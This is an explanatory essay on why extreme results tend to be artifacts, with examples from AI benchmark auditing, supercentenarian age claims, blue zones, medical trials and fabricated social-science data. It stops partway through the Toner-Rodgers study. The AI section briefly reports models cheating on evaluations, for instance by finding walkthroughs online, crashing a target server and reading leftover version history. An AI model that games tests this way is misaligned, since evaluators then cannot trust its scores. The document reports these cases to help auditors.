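# Why extreme outliers in AI evaluation results are often artifacts, and how to audit them

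## Why errors collect at the extremes

The AI evaluation results that draw the most attention are the extreme ones, such as a new model solving far more problems than its predecessor or a capable model solving none. Some of these results are real, but others come from wrong answer keys, leaked answers, cheating or selective reporting. Such faults can move a score much further than most real differences between models do, so even if they affect few ordinary scores, they can account for most of the extreme ones. The same problem occurs in demography, where clerical mistakes account for most claims to have lived past 110.

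### Benchmarks, scores and harnesses

Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a method of marking the answers. The marking is usually automatic, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its account of AI testing. A task might be a multiple-choice question in biology or a bug in a real program for the model to repair. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model gets right.

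The harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools and scores its work. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* splits it into an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the test, and an agent harness, which lets the model act by calling tools. Changing either part can raise or lower the same model's score. A transcript is the full record of what a model wrote and did during a test.

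*Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a post by the evaluation software company Arize, describes how Marius Buleandra of Anthropic found a nine-point gain when comparing a new model with its predecessor on a data analysis test. Before passing the result on, Buleandra read the transcripts and saw that the new model tended to cap the number of rows its database queries returned by adding LIMIT clauses. This happened to avoid a defect in the harness, and much of the gain disappeared once Buleandra fixed the defect.

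The lost part of that gain was an artifact, a result that comes from how someone measured, recorded or reported it rather than from the property under test. One source of artifacts in AI testing is record error, a mistake in the data behind a result, such as a wrong birth date, answer key or test. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader was rejecting "96.12" because it did not exactly match "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs, and with a less restrictive harness, the model scored 95%.

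Contamination means that a model has seen test questions or answers, either in training or during the test. In NIST's logs, some models working on cybersecurity puzzles went online and found walkthroughs. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting how the test is scored instead of doing the task. On other cybersecurity tasks, models were supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server but instead crashed it with a generic flood of traffic. NIST counts both behaviors as cheating.

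Selection can produce an extreme score even when every recorded result is correct. It means choosing which results, attempts or questions count after seeing how they turned out, or by a rule tied to the outcome. A model that solves a task in 30% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time, so a developer who reports only whether any attempt worked can make a weak model look nearly perfect. Counting any success in ten attempts is legitimate if the developer says so, but comparing that score with a rival's single-attempt score is misleading.

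### Twyman's law

Twyman's law, a rule used by market researchers and statisticians, is that any figure that looks interesting or different is usually wrong. Tony Twyman spent more than fifty years measuring British television and radio audiences, according to Daily Research News Online's *Obituary* (2014), and was technical advisor to the board that oversees the television ratings. He apparently never wrote the law down. The textbook chapter *Twyman's Law and Experimentation Trustworthiness* (2020) notes that several versions circulate.

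If a website's user count doubles overnight, the most likely cause is a counting bug, because bugs that large happen more often than real doublings. Ron Kohavi, who has run large programs of online experiments, said in an interview with Statsig, a vendor of experiment software, that when a test shows a 10% improvement in a company's key metrics, the result is wrong nine times out of ten. He offered this as a rule of thumb. How well his estimate applies in another field depends on how often big errors and big real changes occur there. Bayes' rule gives the exact relationship.

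### The probability that a result is an artifact

Take a large collection of reported score changes, each the difference between a new model and the one before it. A fraction p of these records contain a fault and the rest are sound. Let f(x) be the relative frequency (strictly, the probability density) with which faulty records show a change of x points, and s(x) the same for sound records. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a change of x points comes from a faulty record:

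P(faulty | x) = p · f(x) / [ p · f(x) + (1 − p) · s(x) ]

For a given p, the share of records at a change of size x that are faulty depends on the ratio f(x)/s(x). Even when faults are rare (p is small), they can account for most of the records at sizes of change that sound records almost never reach.

Suppose real changes between models follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds of them fall between −3 and +3. Suppose also that 2% of records contain an added error with a standard deviation of 15 points. If the errors are independent of the real changes, their variances add, so the changes in faulty records have a standard deviation of √(3² + 15²), or about 15.3 points.

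Before we consider the size of a change, the odds that its record is faulty are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A gain of 6 points hardly changes these odds, because faulty records are only about 1.3 times as likely as sound ones to show such a gain. But faulty records are about 32,500 times as likely to show a gain of 15 points, which is five standard deviations from the mean of the sound curve. Multiplying 1/49 by 32,500 gives odds of roughly 660 to 1 in favor of a fault. The middle column below gives the resulting probabilities. The right-hand column uses a different assumption, discussed after the table.

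| Gain in points | Chance of an artifact, small real changes only | Chance of an artifact, some real leaps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3% | 3% |
| 9 | 23% | 15% |
| 12 | 90% | 28% |
| 15 | over 99% | 29% |

Among 10,000 such records, 200 are faulty, and about 43 of those show a gain of more than 12 points. The 9,800 sound records contribute, on average, less than one gain that large. Changes of 3 points or less in either direction appear in about 31 faulty records and about 6,700 sound ones. An auditor who checked only the extremes would miss those 31 faulty records. It is fair to call the large gains in faulty records artifacts even though each contains some real change, because when a faulty record shows a gain of 15 points, the expected real change is only about 0.6 points.

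Making faults rarer helps less with more extreme results. If 0.5% of records are faulty instead of 2%, the chance that a result at 9 points is an artifact falls from 23% to 7%, but at 15 points it stays above 99%.

The 2% is an assumption, and the evidence from real benchmarks is only indirect. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. Some of those flags are surely wrong. When the team compared the agent's findings on one benchmark with repairs its maintainers had proposed independently, 58% matched strictly, though the maintainers' list was incomplete. Even if only half the flagged tasks were faulty, that would be about one task in eight. But a broken task often lowers every model's score by the same amount, which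 doesn't affect the difference between two models. A fault creates a false gain only if it affects one model more than the other, as Buleandra's did.

This reasoning can be tested more directly on single questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) examined the pattern of right and wrong answers that many models gave to each question. If a benchmark measures one underlying ability, certain statistics of each question should fall within a predictable range. For instance, a question that weak models pass and strong models fail would look odd. The team sent the questions outside that range to expert reviewers. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions turned out to be faulty. That figure is the maximum rather than the average, but it is what we would expect from Twyman's law.

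### Heavy and light tails

If 5% of the sound records are instead real leaps, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the other assumptions stay the same, a 15-point gain is an artifact only about 29% of the time. The right-hand column of the table hardly rises after 12 points and is still only about 30% at 30 points, because as gains get larger, real leaps and errors become rarer at almost the same rate. So the claim that extreme results are usually artifacts depends on whether errors have heavier tails (the extreme high and low ends of a distribution) than true results do.

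A distribution has a heavy upper tail if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. So when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used this property to work out what can be inferred from an extreme score. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The paper models a score as the sum of a true value V and an independent error X, and considers only the cases whose score passes a threshold as that threshold rises without limit.

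If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the cutoff rises, the average true value of the results above it falls back to the population average, and selecting on the score achieves nothing. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper bound, that average instead grows without limit.

Both bell curves in the worked example are light-tailed by the strict definition, so the encouraging theorem applies, but it offers little reassurance. The expected real part keeps growing with the gain, but for very large gains it is only about 4% of the total, and a benchmark score cannot exceed 100. Over a bounded range, what matters in practice is which distribution is wider around the surprising score.

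Both theorems also assume that error and true value are independent, but Kwa and colleagues say this seems not to hold in practice. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption and constructs a case in which the expected true value falls to zero as the score rises, so picking the top scorers is worse than useless. Independence is doubtful in AI testing too. NIST expects that models that are better at solving problems may also find new ways to cheat, which would make the error larger for the most capable models. A very high score could then be an artifact even when the model is very good.

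We can only learn how heavy the tail of real effects is from data, and internet companies have plenty. They run thousands of A/B tests a year, experiments that show randomly chosen users different versions of a product. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 1,505 of these tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The true effects had such heavy tails that the best-fitting distribution has no finite variance. Their follow-up, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (2019), reports that an analyst who assumed a bell curve with the same overall variance would pull every estimate, large or small, about 60% of the way toward the average. With the heavy-tailed curve, the analyst should instead shrink modest gains heavily and leave outliers nearly unchanged, because the outliers are probably real.

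This result and Twyman's law concern different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. Alex Deng, who co-wrote both Bing papers, also wrote with Kohavi in defense of the law. Azevedo and colleagues assumed that every estimate differs from the truth only by random noise, in experiments with around 20 million users each. Their model leaves out broken logging and wrong keys, so p is zero. They were also studying effects of a fraction of a percent, and an outlier of that size would be unremarkable to Kohavi. For much larger gains, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, reports that Bing runs over 10,000 experiments a year and that a simple change with a very big payoff turns up only once every few years.

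AI testing has no comparable estimate for its extreme results. Large, real gains do occur. By Anthropic's account, scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in one year, though that rise was spread across many models.

### Extremes that come from luck

Luck can also make a score extreme, even when every record behind it is correct. Any measured result reflects both ability and luck, and models at the top of a ranking tend to have had good luck as well as high ability. On a second test, their ability is the same but their luck is usually not as good, so on average their scores fall back toward the middle. Scores at the bottom rise for the same reason, and the effect is called regression to the mean. If luck contributes as much variance as real differences in ability, a model that scores 10 points above average should be expected to score only 5 above on a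 new test of the same kind.

Chance affects small samples most. *Stopping rules and regression to the mean*, from Statistics Done Wrong, a guide to common statistical errors, describes how small schools crowd both the top and the bottom of rankings by test score, so their presence at the top doesn't show that small schools teach better. Kidney cancer rates in US counties follow the same pattern, with both the lowest and the highest rates in thinly populated rural counties. Short benchmarks can be misread in the same way. If a model would answer half of all possible questions correctly, its score has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points on a test of 100 independently drawn questions, and half a percentage point on a test of 10,000.

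*A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) reanalyzes a published test of a new web page. On the new page, 12 of 75 visitors did what the site's owner wanted, against 3 of 82 on the old page, a gain of 337%. The p-value was 0.009, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the new page had no effect. But with so few visitors, the test had only about a 3% chance of detecting an improvement of realistic size. Using that figure in Bayes' rule, and generously assuming that a third of such ideas work, Kohavi and colleagues calculated a 63% probability that the new page had no real effect. In tens of thousands of experiments at four large companies, they had never seen a change improve this measure by anything near 337%.

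The visitor counts in that test may all have been right, whereas an extreme caused by a fault comes from wrong measurements. Repeating the test also affects the two differently. A lucky gain would shrink with more visitors or a fresh set of questions, but a persistent fault would remain. A wrong answer key marks the same answers wrong on every run. Buleandra's new model would likewise have kept adding its LIMIT clauses, so averaging a hundred runs would only have made the false nine points look more certain.

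Some faults disappear when a test is repeated, provided the evaluator resets everything between runs. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier attempts. Starting each attempt from a clean copy removes that advantage, but rerunning the test in the same workspace could give the model even more to read.

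## Claims to have lived past 110

The 2000 US census listed 1,388 supercentenarians, people aged 110 or over. Medicare's records for the same year showed 105. About a decade later, *Typologies of Extreme Longevity Myths* (Young, Desjardins and colleagues, 2011) estimated that 60 to 70 were alive in the country, roughly one in five million people. Real supercentenarians are so rare that a small number of mistakes can easily outnumber them.

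### How many claims are false

Young and colleagues studied how the share of false claims changes with age. They searched the Social Security Death Index, which covers about 95% of US deaths, for people who died between 1980 and 2009 at a recorded age of 110 or more. They then counted how many also appeared on a list of validated supercentenarians maintained by the Gerontology Research Group, a network of academic and amateur investigators. They used only the years of birth and death, so each age group spans two possible ages.

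| Recorded age at death | Claims | Validated | Share not validated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110–111 | 610 | 219 | 64% |
| 111–112 | 372 | 109 | 71% |
| 112–113 | 257 | 63 | 75% |
| 113–114 | 190 | 27 | 86% |
| 114–115 | 222 | 16 | 93% |
| 115–120 | 188 | 5 | 97% |
| 120–130 | 84 | 0 | 100% |

Young and colleagues report that the share of invalid claims rises from 65% at age 110–111 to 98% by 115 and 100% from 120. The 98% matches the rate for all 272 claims at 115 or above, but the rate for the 115–116 group alone is 94%.

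The number of validated deaths roughly halves with each extra year of age, as expected if about half of the people this old die each year. The number of other claims falls much more slowly, from 391 at 110–111 to 163 at 113–114, then rises to 206 at 114–115, and the claims continue up to a recorded age of 130. So the errors have a much heavier tail than the true ages, which is when extreme results are mostly artifacts.

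A claim is "invalid" here if the person was missing from the validated list, so a real supercentenarian unknown to the investigators would count as a false claim. Young and colleagues think they missed few people at the highest ages, because reporters and proud relatives draw attention to them. Someone who died at 110 without publicity would be easier to miss, so the 65% is less reliable than the figures for older ages.

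*Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2019) found a lower rate with a different method. It checked 930 death records of Americans born in 1900 against early censuses, birth certificates and military records. It could not confirm the person's age in 12% of cases at age 100, 17% at 105 and 35% at 109 and over. The gap between the studies may be partly because everyone in the older study's supercentenarian groups was born before 1900, when record-keeping was generally worse.

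Michel Poulain, a Belgian demographer and one of Young's co-authors, gives a third set of figures, for Belgium. In his experience, administrative errors account for 1% of claims at age 100, 5% at 105, 50% at 110 and 100% at 115. These are one specialist's estimates, and the last can only rest on a handful of people because Belgium is a small country. The error rates at a given age differ among the three sources, but in all of them the rate rises steeply with age.

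### How rare errors take over

Some false ages start as copying mistakes. Eva Jourdan of France supposedly died at 112, but she was 102. Someone had copied her birth year, 1890, as 1880. Other people have a motive to exaggerate their age. Eddlee Bankhead of Pennsylvania added 16 years to his when he applied for social security in 1956, so his recorded age at death was 116. Some supposed supercentenarians have already died. Sogen Kato of Japan, officially 111 in 2010, turned out to have been dead since 1978.

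Such errors can be very rare in middle age and still dominate the records of the very old. Newman (2018) explained why in *Errors as a primary cause of late-life mortality deceleration and plateaus*. Suppose that one in every 1,000 people with a recorded age of 50 is really 40. Adult death rates double about every eight years of age (the Gompertz law), so these people are less than half as likely to die in a given year as people who really are 50. Because the correctly recorded people die at a higher rate, the misrecorded people make up a growing share of the survivors. Errors in the other direction disappear, because people who are older than their papers show die sooner.

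This process is called enrichment. The share of errors rises because correct cases drop out, even without new errors. Newman applied it to French women born in 1875. If 0.1% of the women recorded as 50 had overstated ages, such women would make up over 13% of those recorded as 100.

A simplified calculation gives nearly the same answer. The table below follows 10 million people recorded as 50, of whom 10,000 are really 40. It assumes a death rate of 1% a year at a true age of 50, doubling every eight years.

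| Recorded age | Correctly recorded survivors | Survivors who are ten years younger | Share of records that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9,990,000 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 70 | 5,836,000 | 7,980 | 0.1% |
| 80 | 2,373,000 | 5,460 | 0.2% |
| 90 | 279,000 | 2,220 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1,717 | 261 | 13% |
| 105 | 15 | 35 | 71% |
| 110 | fewer than 1 | about 2 | 99% |

The number of false records also falls with age, but far more slowly. Someone ten years younger than their recorded age is about 150 times as likely to reach a recorded age of 100 as someone whose record is correct. So p, the fraction of faulty records in the Bayes formula from the previous section, grows with age.

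### The dispute over Italian records

The last two rows of the table depend on death rates continuing to double after 100, and demographers disagree about whether they do. In 2018 Barbi and colleagues studied 3,836 deaths in Italy after age 105 and reported that the death rate stops rising beyond that age. In a comment published alongside his other paper, Newman argued that rare age errors could produce the same plateau.

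Kenneth Wachter, who co-wrote the Italian study, replied to that comment in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* (Wachter, 2018). He objected that Newman's error rates look small but have absurd consequences. Under Newman's assumptions, only 64 in every million people aged 100 survive to 110, so even a few 100-year-olds with overstated ages would outnumber the real 110-year-olds. Virtually everyone over 110 in the Italian data would then have to be ten years younger than recorded. Wachter finds this implausible because the researchers had a copy of each person's birth registration. Italian officials entered births in order in bound volumes, with a separate volume for each year and municipality, so a clerk could hardly have put a birth in the wrong year.

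"Virtually everyone" is a little too strong. Wachter's own formula implies that 95% of records at age 110 would be false at the higher of Newman's two error rates, and 80% at the lower. Both figures depend on how many real 100-year-olds survive. If half of them die each year, about one in 1,000 reaches 110, and the figures drop to 56% and 20%. So assuming an error rate can't show whether the plateau is real, because the effect of errors depends on how fast people die at those ages, which is what the two sides disagree about.

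Wachter's point about the bound volumes is stronger, since it concerns how the actual records were made. But it only rules out entering a birth in the wrong year. A correct birth record can still be attached to the wrong person, as happened to Damiana Sette of Sardinia, who supposedly died at 110 but was really 107. Her parents had given her the name of an older sister who died in infancy, and a transcription error decades later replaced her details with the sister's.

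Gavrilov and Gavrilova agree with Wachter that Newman's model exaggerates the errors, and they consider the Italian records good from age 110 upward. They are less sure about ages 105 to 109, because Barbi and colleagues did not explain in detail how they checked those ages. They noticed a dip in the Italian death rate at exactly 100, which probably comes from people in their nineties rounding their ages up. In their American data, the plateau in death rates became a continuing rise once they removed people whose ages they could not confirm. That supports Newman's mechanism, though it doesn't show that Italian records contain as many errors as American ones.

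### How demographers validate an age

Age validation means checking a claimed age against independent documents from different points in a person's life. Young and colleagues' rules start with a document from as close to the birth as possible, ideally the birth registration. If the registration hasn't survived, a substitute should date from within 20 years of the birth, such as a 1900 census entry listing a child of three. Later documents often just record what the person told an official. In 2009 the BBC reported that Tuti Yusupova of Uzbekistan, supposedly 129, had a birth certificate, but the document in its video dated from 1997.

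The investigator must then show that the early record describes the same person, by matching the place of birth and the names of parents, siblings, spouse or children. The most thorough method is family reconstitution, which means assembling the birth, marriage and death records of the whole family. It can expose a reused name like Damiana Sette's, or two births too close together to be possible.

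Further documents help only if they don't come from the same original source. Sakhan Dosova of Kazakhstan, supposedly 130, had a passport, an identity card and a census record from late in life, but officials could have copied the birth date in any of these from another. The events of the person's life must also fit the claimed date of birth. When Antisa Khvichava of Georgia celebrated her "130th" birthday, her oldest son was 70, so she would have had to give birth to him at 60.

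Young and colleagues also say that the older the claimed age, the stronger the proof should be, a rule that can also apply to surprising AI scores. For ages 105 to 109, they mention a suggestion that proof of birth and death is enough. At 110, they require proof of birth, proof of survival to that age, and proof that both records concern the same person. A claim to 120 needs many different documents that all agree.

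A fixed standard would not work because a larger share of claims are false at higher ages. Suppose a check accepts every true claim and one false claim in 20. At age 110–111, where about 65% of claims are false, around 8% of accepted claims would be false. From 115 up, where 98% of claims are false, 71% of accepted claims would be false. To be as reliable from 115 up as at 110–111, the check could accept only about one false claim in 500.

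Disproving an age is easier than proving one. A single clear contradiction is usually enough to rule out a claim permanently, but Young and colleagues say a validation is never final, because a new document could always overturn it.

### Vilcabamba and Jeanne Calment

In 1973 the Harvard physician Alexander Leaf wrote that people in Vilcabamba, a mountain village in Ecuador, lived to extraordinary ages. Of its 819 inhabitants, nine were supposedly over 100, and one of them claimed to be 142. Admirers credited the mountain water, constant exercise and isolation.

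The sex ratio was already a warning sign. Seven of the nine were men, although about 85% of centenarians are women. At that rate, a group of nine would include seven or more men only about once in 20,000 times. Leaf grew suspicious of inconsistencies in the villagers' stories and brought in two researchers, Richard Mazess and Sylvia Forman. In 1979 they reported that Vilcabamba had no centenarians. The oldest person was 96, and those who claimed to be over 100 averaged 86.

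Leaf had at first believed what people told him, but even claims that someone has checked can be false. The *Guinness Book of World Records*, which had demanded documents for decades, accepted Shigechiyo Izumi of Japan as 113 in 1978 and later as the first person known to reach 120. In 1987 Japanese researchers concluded that he had probably died at 105.

Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122 years and 164 days, still the accepted record. The oldest validated American in the table above was 118 or 119. But the 100% false-claim rate beyond 120 is weak evidence against Calment's age, because most claims that extreme come from places without good records. *The validity of Blue Zones demography* (Austad and Pes, 2025) cites at least 30 documents supporting her case and describes her as one of the best-validated supercentenarians ever.

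Critics of Jeanne Calment's claim propose that she died in 1934, that her family reported her daughter's death instead, and that the daughter took over her identity. Gavrilov and Gavrilova point out that this would also explain the perfect paper trail, since census officials would not have noticed the switch. Later documents would record the mother's date of birth whether or not the switch happened, so having many of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Evidence connecting the woman who died in 1997 to the Jeanne Calment of before 1934 would be much stronger.

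Gavrilov and Gavrilova think a DNA test could settle the matter, and the aging researcher Steve Horvath has offered to test a sample (Lawler, 2024). When Gavrilov and Gavrilova raised their doubts, they acknowledged that most scientists accept the record. The switch remains a hypothesis, but it is the kind of error that is hardest to rule out from consistent paperwork.

### The blue zones

Similar doubts surround the blue zones, small regions where unusually many people supposedly live past 90 or 100. The best-known are in Sardinia, Okinawa in Japan, Nicoya in Costa Rica and the Greek island of Ikaria. *Supercentenarian and remarkable age records exhibit patterns indicative of clerical errors* (Newman, 2024) argues that fraud and error produce most records of remarkable ages. Newman found that poverty and short average lifespans predict more of these records, even though both should make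 very old people rarer. In the United States, the number of supercentenarian records fell by 69–82% when states introduced birth certificates.

Austad and Pes reply that this evidence mostly concerns people over 110, whereas blue zones are defined by how many people reach 90 or 100. In the worked example above, overstating the ages of 1.3% of 50-year-olds by ten years would triple the number of recorded centenarians. Tripling the number recorded as reaching 90 would require errors in 29% of the records. An excess of 90-year-olds is therefore much harder to explain by overstated ages. Unreported deaths are a different problem, because a dead person can remain in the records indefinitely.

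Claims about centenarians need to be checked person by person, and the most thorough checks are in Sardinia. Demographers doubted the first reports from Sardinia in 1999 and sent Poulain to investigate. In a statement accompanying WNYC's *How to Live Forever (or Die Trying)*, he says they expected him to explain the errors, but he soon became convinced that the ages were correct. He and his colleagues compared civil registers that began in 1866 with older church records and reconstructed the families of all six villages in the zone. About 0.5% of the people born there between 1880 and 1900 reached 100, nearly three times the share in Sardinia as a whole. Men and women reached 100 in about equal numbers. An unusual share of men had been a warning sign in Vilcabamba, but in Sardinia the documents supported the ages.

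In Nicoya, the exceptional survival is limited to men born before 1930. Researchers there compared birth, death and electoral records, using identity numbers that point to the page and line of each person's birth entry. When Pes, Poulain and the writer Dan Buettner checked 35 supposed centenarians in 2007, they rejected one, a man who claimed to be 107 but was not yet 100.

War destroyed many birth records in Okinawa, and officials reconstructed them from surviving copies. In a later check of 52 centenarians there, 49 had given ages that matched their documents. Okinawa also had an unplanned check in 2010, when the Kato case led officials across Japan to look for their oldest residents in person. Newspapers had reported 230,000 missing centenarians, mostly because two national registries disagreed about who had died. Officials found that about 600 were really missing, none of them in Okinawa.

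The evidence from Ikaria is weaker. Most of its oldest inhabitants had no birth records, its birth registers are complete only from 1913, and the main validation report is unpublished. The researchers relied on municipal lists and on interviews with everyone aged 90 or over. *Blue Zones, an Analysis of Existing Evidence through a Scoping Review* treats the zones in Sardinia, Okinawa and Nicoya as established but lists Ikaria as still under investigation. It finds no scientific basis for a fifth commonly cited blue zone, Loma Linda in California. Buettner, who popularized the term, told WNYC that he had named Loma Linda a blue zone "absent a clear criteria".

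More broadly, Newman objects that nobody can know how many errors go undetected. In an essay that Fight Aging!'s *The Broad Prevalence of Bad Epidemiological Data for Exceptional Human Life Expectancy* (2026) quotes, he imagines 100 centenarians, one of whom has been replaced by a younger sibling. The papers are genuine and the sibling knows the family history, so checking documents would not reveal the swap. He adds that at least 72% of centenarian records in Greece turned out to be pension fraud, which demographers had overlooked for decades.

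Newman's general argument about errors does not refute the results from the three better-documented blue zones. He is right that the errors found so far do not show how many remain, and Austad and Pes go too far in calling the chance of a wrong birth date in Sardinia "virtually zero". But hidden errors would have to be common, and concentrated in the blue zones, to produce a threefold excess of centenarians there. Family reconstitution also catches some mix-ups between siblings, as it did with Damiana Sette. Fletcher (2026), in *The long standing dumpster fire of ‘longevity science’ books*, similarly concludes that Newman's book *Morbid* makes a correct point about data errors but does not debunk longevity science as a whole.

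Much of the defense comes from people with a stake in the outcome. Pes helped discover the blue zones, and Austad is scientific director of the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), which now guides research on them. AFAR's *Scientists Set a Formal Definition for “Blue Zones”* (April 2026) requires a place to show both unusually long survival after 70 and unusually high odds of living from 70 to 100, compared with three of the longest-lived countries. The place must also have records good enough to validate ages and let qualified outside researchers examine them.

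## Very large effects and fabricated data in science

Medical researchers can repeat trials to see directly how many extreme results hold up, while demographers have to rely on records because they can't repeat a person's life.

### Very large effects in medical trials

*Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions* (Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis, 2012) examined 85,002 forest plots from the Cochrane Database, a collection of reviews that combine the trials on a medical question. Each forest plot shows the trials of one comparison side by side. The plots covered 228,220 trials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Striking study results, little reliability* (2012).

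The team called an effect very large if it was statistically significant and had an odds ratio of at least 5. For example, if half of treated patients recover (odds of 1 to 1) and only a sixth of untreated patients do (odds of 1 to 5), the odds ratio is 5. About 16% of the plots contained at least one effect this large, and in 61% of those plots, such an effect appeared in the first published trial. The trials behind these effects were typically small. "Events" in the table are patients who had the measured outcome, such as recovery.

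| Where the very large effect appeared | Forest plots | Median events in the trial | Median odds ratio in the trial | Median after adding other trials | Share that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First published trial | 8,239 | 18 | 11.88 | 4.20 | 90% |
| Later trials only | 5,158 | 15 | 10.02 | 2.60 | 98% |

The combined figures still include the original trial, so the other trials alone would usually show an even smaller effect. In a random sample of 500 topics with a very large effect, the combined effect stayed very large and highly significant in only 46, none of which concerned deaths. In the whole database, the team found only one treatment with a large, well-supported benefit for survival, a machine that oxygenates the blood of newborns with severe respiratory failure.

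Many of these treatments probably worked, though much less well than the first trial suggested. An odds ratio of 4.2 is still a big effect, so Ioannidis's statement to the Los Angeles Times that the effects "largely go away" is too strong for the first trials.

Much of the shrinkage is regression to the mean, and the usual threshold for significance makes it worse in small trials. Suppose a treatment really halves the risk of a rare complication, and a trial with two equal groups records 18 complications. For the result to be significant in the treatment's favor, at least 14 of them must occur in the control group, so the treatment must appear to cut the risk at least 3.5-fold. That happens in about 23% of such trials, and in about 10% the apparent effect is fivefold or more. Even without any mistakes, every significant result in its favor therefore exaggerates the benefit.

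Van Zwet and colleagues (2023) found this problem across 23,551 trials from the same database. Most had far less chance of detecting the treatment's actual effect than the 80% or 90% their designers had planned for, so statistically significant estimates tended to be serious overestimates. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* (2026) reports that odds ratios were on average 15% more favorable in small trials than in large ones, and 19% more favorable in small trials that came out before the first large trial.

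### LaCour and Green's canvassing study

Repeating a study can also expose fabricated data. In 2014 the journal *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour, a graduate student at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the political scientist Donald Green. They reported that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel much more warmly toward gay people, and that the change lasted over a year.

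David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and set out to extend it. LaCour and Green had reported that 12% of the voters they invited agreed to take part, but far fewer agreed in Broockman and Kalla's pilot. Broockman and Kalla called the survey firm they believed had done the original work to ask about its methods. The firm said it knew nothing about the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

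With Peter Aronow, a statistician and political scientist, they then analyzed the data LaCour had posted. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, concentrated on the "feeling thermometer", a question that asks people to rate their warmth toward a group from 0 to 100. They found several problems:

- **The first answers matched a different survey.** LaCour had supposedly recruited two separate groups of voters in Los Angeles County. Both groups' ratings had the same distribution as a 2012 national survey to which he had access. The ratings differed clearly from six other comparison samples, including the Californians in that same national survey.
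- **People were too consistent.** Thermometer ratings usually fluctuate a lot when people answer again. Among voters in the second study whom nobody had canvassed, the correlation between the first and second ratings was 0.97. None of the 3,160 follow-up ratings strayed far from a bell curve around the person's first answer.
- **Round numbers disappeared.** In the first round, 19% of those voters answered exactly 50, a common choice on such scales. In the second round only 3% did. Meanwhile, the number answering exactly 0 rose from one to 38.
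- **Canvassers seemed to reach people at random.** People who answer the door usually differ from those who don't, but in these data the two groups had the same initial attitudes.

Broockman and colleagues reproduced most of these patterns with a simple procedure. They took the ratings from the national survey, added random noise with a standard deviation of 8.4 points, and changed any result below 0 or above 100 to the nearest limit. A statistical test could not distinguish the outcome from LaCour's third round of ratings. The procedure also explains the extra zeros, since noise would push some low ratings below 0 and they would then be changed to 0.

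The team also considered innocent explanations. LaCour might have posted the wrong file, but the file exactly reproduced a published estimate of 6.8 points. The survey might have changed the question format after the first round, which could explain the missing 50s, but then the later rounds should have resembled each other at least as closely as they resembled the first, and they didn't.

Broockman and colleagues based their case on the number of irregularities and on one simple procedure that accounted for nearly all of them. They wrote that no single irregularity was definitive. Green asked for a retraction, and PBS reported that *Science* retracted the paper on May 28, 2015.

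But fabricated evidence doesn't make a claim false. Broockman and Kalla later ran a real experiment in Miami, in which 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters. They reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) that a conversation of about ten minutes could markedly reduce prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) presented this as a sign that the 2014 finding was correct after all. The experiment supports the broader idea that a short conversation can have a lasting effect, but it concerned a different prejudice and covered a shorter period than LaCour had claimed.

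### Toner-Rodgers's study of AI and materials discovery

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described a large, unnamed US firm that had introduced an AI tool for proposing new materials to 1,018 scientists, with teams starting at randomly chosen times. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more product prototypes. The paper reported that the output of the top tenth of scientists rose by 81%, while the bottom third gained little.

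Leading economists praised the work, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, was an early doubter. According to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (Dugan and Lahart, 2025), Elkan thought the technology sounded too good for May 2022, when the firm had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two US materials companies with so many scientists, 3M and Corning, and wondered why either would keep such a success secret. In January 2025 he wrote to the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who had advised Toner-Rodgers, and they began to investigate.

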